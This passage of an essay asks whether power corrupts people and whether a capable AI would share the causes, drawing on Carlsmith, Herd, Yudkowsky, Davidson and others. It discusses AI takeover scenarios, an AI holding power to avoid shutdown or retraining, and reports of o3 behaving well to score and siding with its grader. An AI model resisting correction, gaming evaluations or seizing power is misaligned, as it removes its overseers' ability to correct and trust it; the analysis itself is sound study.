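By the same argument, if only exactly the right values are safe, I can trust nobody but myself with the future, and not even myself next year, because a book or a love affair may change me slightly. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that fills it with paperclips. But he thinks anyone who accepts the argument about AI should explain why it doesn't apply to people.

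He also suggests that people get along partly because nobody has that much power. Checks and balances give us "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as dictators. On this view, the danger from AI has as much to do with the balance of power as with values. Having many AIs instead of one wouldn't necessarily help, since people could still fare badly if none of the AIs cared about them.

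One reader objected that if adding powerful beings with different values to the world were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too. Every new person slightly reduces everyone else's share of power, but the reader doubted that life would be better for him with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all differences in values are dangerous. It works because new people trade with us and live under the same laws. The reader made an exception for AIs that were warlike or united against humans, but his objection doesn't address a single agent that no one can stop.

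In a later essay, Carlsmith separates value fragility from disagreement on reflection, which concerns whether people who start with slightly different feelings and convictions would still differ after thinking everything through. People might converge on the same values even though any difference would have been disastrous, or they might never converge but be quite happy with each other's ideal worlds.

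He guesses that small variations on one person would often converge. He also points out that some values clearly aren't fragile. For example, someone who wants at least one paperclip will be satisfied in a world run by someone who wants as many as possible. An agent that gets 99 percent of what it wants from a small share of the world's resources has less reason to fight for the rest, though it might still take the rest if that were easy. The survey participants who thought $10 million would be enough for an ideal life may have values like this, while those who wanted as much as they could get don't.

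Museveni's changing limits show that one man's stated standards can shift a long way in forty years. That is evidence about disagreement, although he didn't spend those years reflecting carefully with honest advisers. It isn't evidence about fragility. A president who overstays can do great harm and still leave behind a country with farms, weddings and football, and nobody in history has optimised hard enough to show whether slightly wrong values lose nearly everything.

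### Has any ruler had enough power to count?

Rulers spend much of their power on keeping it, so we rarely see what they would do with power they couldn't lose. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one...* (2026), Seth Herd and a writer who posts as cousin_it debate whether we can learn anything from history about that situation. They consider what a person would do with an obedient superintelligence, which would give its owner far more power than any ruler has had. They still disagreed when they published, after about ten rounds of drafts.

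cousin_it thinks history is a good guide because subjects have usually fared worse when power was more absolute. His main example is Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. This comparison is useful because the ruler was the same in both cases, so the difference can't be due to the kind of man who becomes king. But the Congolese also lived far away and produced rubber that made Leopold rich, so distance and profit could explain some of the difference.

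In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd takes the opposite view, that "secure power probably purifies." He argues that past rulers treated people badly because they feared torture or death if they lost power, because their advisers lied to them, or because kindness cost them money. In the Soviet region of Ryazan, for example, a party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that production suffered for years. Herd thinks a ruler with an honest superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and no need to exploit anyone, and could make everyone rich just by asking the AI to do it.

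Suppose a ruler cares so little about other people that he gives them only 0.1 percent of everything. If AI made the world's output 10,000 times larger, that share would be ten times what the whole world produces today. But a ruler who spent the same share on making people fear him would also be spending ten times today's output.

Herd's argument therefore depends on people having more goodwill than cruelty, which he thinks is true of nearly everyone. He gives a 90 to 99 percent chance that one person with secure control of a superintelligence would produce good or very good results. That seems far too confident, although he says repeatedly that he is very uncertain. One of his main historical examples is Russian serfdom, and he says everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models.

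A reader of Herd's essay compared it to the claim that real dictatorship has never been tried. The reader argued that most people have chances to profit by hurting someone weaker, and good people don't take them. If the powerful hurt others whenever they gained from it, their behavior shows what they are like. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to a ruler with a superintelligence. That answers the worry about greed, but not about people who enjoy dominating others.

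In the discussion of the debate, another reader pointed out that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. A secure dictator might therefore want to control people's opinions. Herd agreed this was a concern, but thought the easiest way to win people's approval would be to make their lives better.

We can test Herd's idea a little by looking at people whose power or money was fairly secure. Managers sold off businesses when courts made their jobs safer, and the king of Bhutan gave up his throne though nobody was trying to take it. But billionaires are fairly secure too, and most of the living signers of the Giving Pledge hadn't given away half of their wealth after 15 years. Security seems to remove one reason for wanting more power or money, but some people have other reasons.

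If Herd is right that insecurity makes rulers behave badly, that is some reason to worry about AI. Developers can shut down or retrain an AI whenever they like, so its position is less secure than any king's. An AI with aims that retraining would frustrate would have the same reason as an insecure ruler to hold on to power, even if it didn't want power for its own sake.

### Would an AI share the cause?

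Yudkowsky thinks that people evolved to be corrupted by power and that a well-designed AI wouldn't be. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he wrote that a friendly AI being corrupted by power would be "like it starting to bleed red blood." He argued that the tendency depends on circuits that natural selection built into human brains, and that nobody would write them into an AI by accident.

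Yudkowsky concluded from this that people should follow a rule against cheating to seize power, even when cheating seems to be for the good of the tribe. In his view, they can't trust their sense that the tribe would be better off with them in charge, because evolution distorted it. A society of AIs without the distortion wouldn't need the rule and could simply do whatever had the best consequences. If he is wrong about AI, exempting it from the rule would be dangerous.

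He was writing about an AI whose character comes from its design. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and then from rewards. They could pick up human habits from the writing without having the circuits that produced those habits in people. This apparently happened when models deferred to characters of higher rank. It is less clear whether they also pick up a tendency to seek power.

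Competition could also shape AI systems in some of the ways natural selection shaped people. *The selfish machine* describes an argument by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, that rivalry between companies and between militaries already subjects AI systems to a kind of natural selection, which will make them selfish and eager to dominate. Whether that happens depends on which traits competition favours. Companies also want assistants that do as customers ask, so competition might favour obedience in some markets and ruthlessness in others.

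Even if Yudkowsky is right, he has ruled out only one possible cause. The table gives a rough judgment of whether each main explanation for people's excesses would also apply to an AI.

| Why people go too far | Would a capable AI share it? |
|---|---|
| An evolved taste for power | Not by evolution, but perhaps by imitation |
| Money or power becomes pleasant through association | Possibly, if training often rewards gaining resources |
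| Rewards strengthen habits of acquisition | Quite likely, because training works in a similar way |
| More power serves unchanged aims | Yes, for most aims |
| Losing power is dangerous | Yes, if shutdown or retraining would frustrate its aims |
| Subordinates hide the truth | Less, if it can check the facts itself |
| Ambitious people win power | Depends on which models developers choose to deploy |

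An AI could behave as some powerful people do without sharing all of these causes, so premise 4 is more plausible than it would be if corruption had a single evolved source. But an AI would have a different mixture of causes, so we can't assume it would go too far as often as people do, or to the same degree.

An AI's drives might also be unlike anything in the table. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith suggests that alien drives could still lead to safe behaviour in new situations. Image-recognition systems, for example, can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on an AI with such drives to turn down power over humans when it is smarter than we are.

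### Limits that people have and AI may lack

A ruler has one body and one fairly small brain, and eventually dies. He can't rewrite his own mind or copy himself to run the army, so he needs other people, who may refuse, leak or defect. An AI might escape most of these limits. Copies of an AI could run many institutions at once, and if they shared its aims, it would have less need for allies.

The need for other people may be the most important limit on human power that might not apply to capable AI. Kings had to keep soldiers loyal, and governments need workers who pay taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken such checks without a sudden takeover, by replacing human labour and thinking in more and more places. Voting and consumer choice would also lose some of their force. If many decent rulers were decent only because they needed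 people, we can learn little from their record about how an AI without that need would behave.

An AI that could rewrite itself might do better than Carnegie. It could notice that it behaves badly in some setting and remove the flaw, as Turner's kind man would like to. But it could also remove a scruple, perhaps quickly. Dai similarly worries, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, that even a well-meaning AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. Carnegie had decades to return to his original purpose, while an AI whose means grew much faster might do irreversible things before it had the chance.

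Developers have advantages over an AI that nobody had over Museveni. They can put the same model through a situation thousands of times, change one detail, read much of its reasoning and retrain it if they don't like the result. They could also run the experiment that would settle most questions about rulers: record what a model says a manager may properly do, train it for a long time on tasks where it controls others, and check whether its standards or conduct have changed compared with a copy that never had control.

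*AI safety seems hard to measure*, by Holden Karnofsky, describes two problems with relying on such tests. Tests on systems that can't yet deceive or manipulate people are like medical research that uses only lab mice. Even if AI systems with roughly human abilities behave well, we may not learn much from that about systems far more capable than any person. A model may also behave well because it expects good behavior to score well, as o3 apparently did when it was more honest late in training. Testing is still a great advantage, but it is most useful while the system can't tell a test from a real opportunity.

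### Is a human takeover worse than an AI takeover?

Tom Davidson weighed many of these differences in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which compares an AI that seizes control of the world with a person who uses AI to do it. He argues that evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and that ordinary life often still does. Developers, by contrast, at least try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and can watch an AI far more closely than society can watch a person.

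He therefore expects the average AI to have better values than the average person. But an average AI wouldn't seize power, so we have to compare the AIs and people who would. Suppose people's values score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. AIs' values score 1 on average, with a larger standard deviation of 2 because we know less about what their values will be. If only agents with scores below −2 seize power, the AIs that do so average about −2.9, which is worse than the average of about −2.4 for the people who do, even though AIs in general have better values.

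Davidson then questions this framing. Whether an agent seizes power probably depends less on how good its aims are than on how much it respects laws and other people's wishes. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but they might still have given it fairly good aims. A person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed, and might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which seems less likely for an AI. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

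Commenters on the LessWrong version of the article disagreed about nearly every step. One thought AI systems would behave much like humans once they had similar opportunities and incentives. Others expected more training that rewards an AI for results, however it gets them, and thought this would make its aims much harder to control. Davidson had raised a similar concern, that most future training might take place in automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness. The later finding that o3 increasingly sided with its grader gives this worry more support than it had in early 2025.

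Another commenter argued that an AI would be far more likely than a human to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants that. Someone replied that we don't have good evidence for this, since no human has ever been able to replace everyone else at will. They added that conquerors were sometimes kind because they needed supporters, and that even Hitler protected his inner circle and might have killed far more people if he hadn't needed anyone.

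The first commenter answered that most of what people want, beyond physical comfort, involves other people. A tyrant needs people around whether he wants them to love him or to cower. The other commenter thought a tyrant might find AI companions more satisfying. The record of the rich and powerful supports the first commenter's claim, since many of them kept seeking admiration or control long after they could buy anything. But it can't show whether admiration from an AI would have satisfied them.

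### If growing means are only part of the cause

Premise 3, that people go too far because their means grow, is probably true of some people and not others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 rulers reach the end of their terms and 50 try to stay. Of those 50, 25 always meant to stay, 15 are afraid to leave and 10 have come to love power. Among the 75 who didn't always mean to stay, office changed the aims of only 10, or 13 percent. An AI that could come to love power but had no reason to fear losing it might resemble those 10. If it also had a reason to fear replacement, the comparable figure would be 25 of 75, or 33 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the share of presidents who overstay can't be used to forecast what AI will do.

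Before they gained power, the rulers who always meant to stay could look just like those who later changed. Good conduct by people with little power is therefore weak evidence that they would behave well with much more. This is true whether power reveals people's values or alters them, so it doesn't depend on how the 50 divide up. It should apply to AI too, unless developers can examine an AI's aims much more directly than voters can examine a candidate's.

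The rulers who tried to stay in power presumably also had families, hobbies and scruples, so having many context-bound values isn't enough to keep an agent within its earlier limits. This conclusion requires only that people have such values and that some people still go too far. It is compatible with Turner's argument that imperfect values can still lead to good results, but it counts against treating a mixture of values as a safeguard in itself.

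Outside checks are also useful under all three explanations, because a court or a crowd can stop a ruler without knowing why he wants to stay in power. But limits on European monarchs blocked the benefits of able rulers as well as the damage from bad ones. Checks also work only while the agent can't overpower or get around them, which is harder to guarantee with a very capable AI.

The prediction that an AI will lose good values as it gains power depends on the stronger version of premise 3, in which having greater means changes what an agent wants. If selection explains most of the record instead, developers have more reason for hope, because they can choose an AI's starting values more deliberately than voters choose a president's. Their main worry would then be choosing badly and not finding out until the AI had power.
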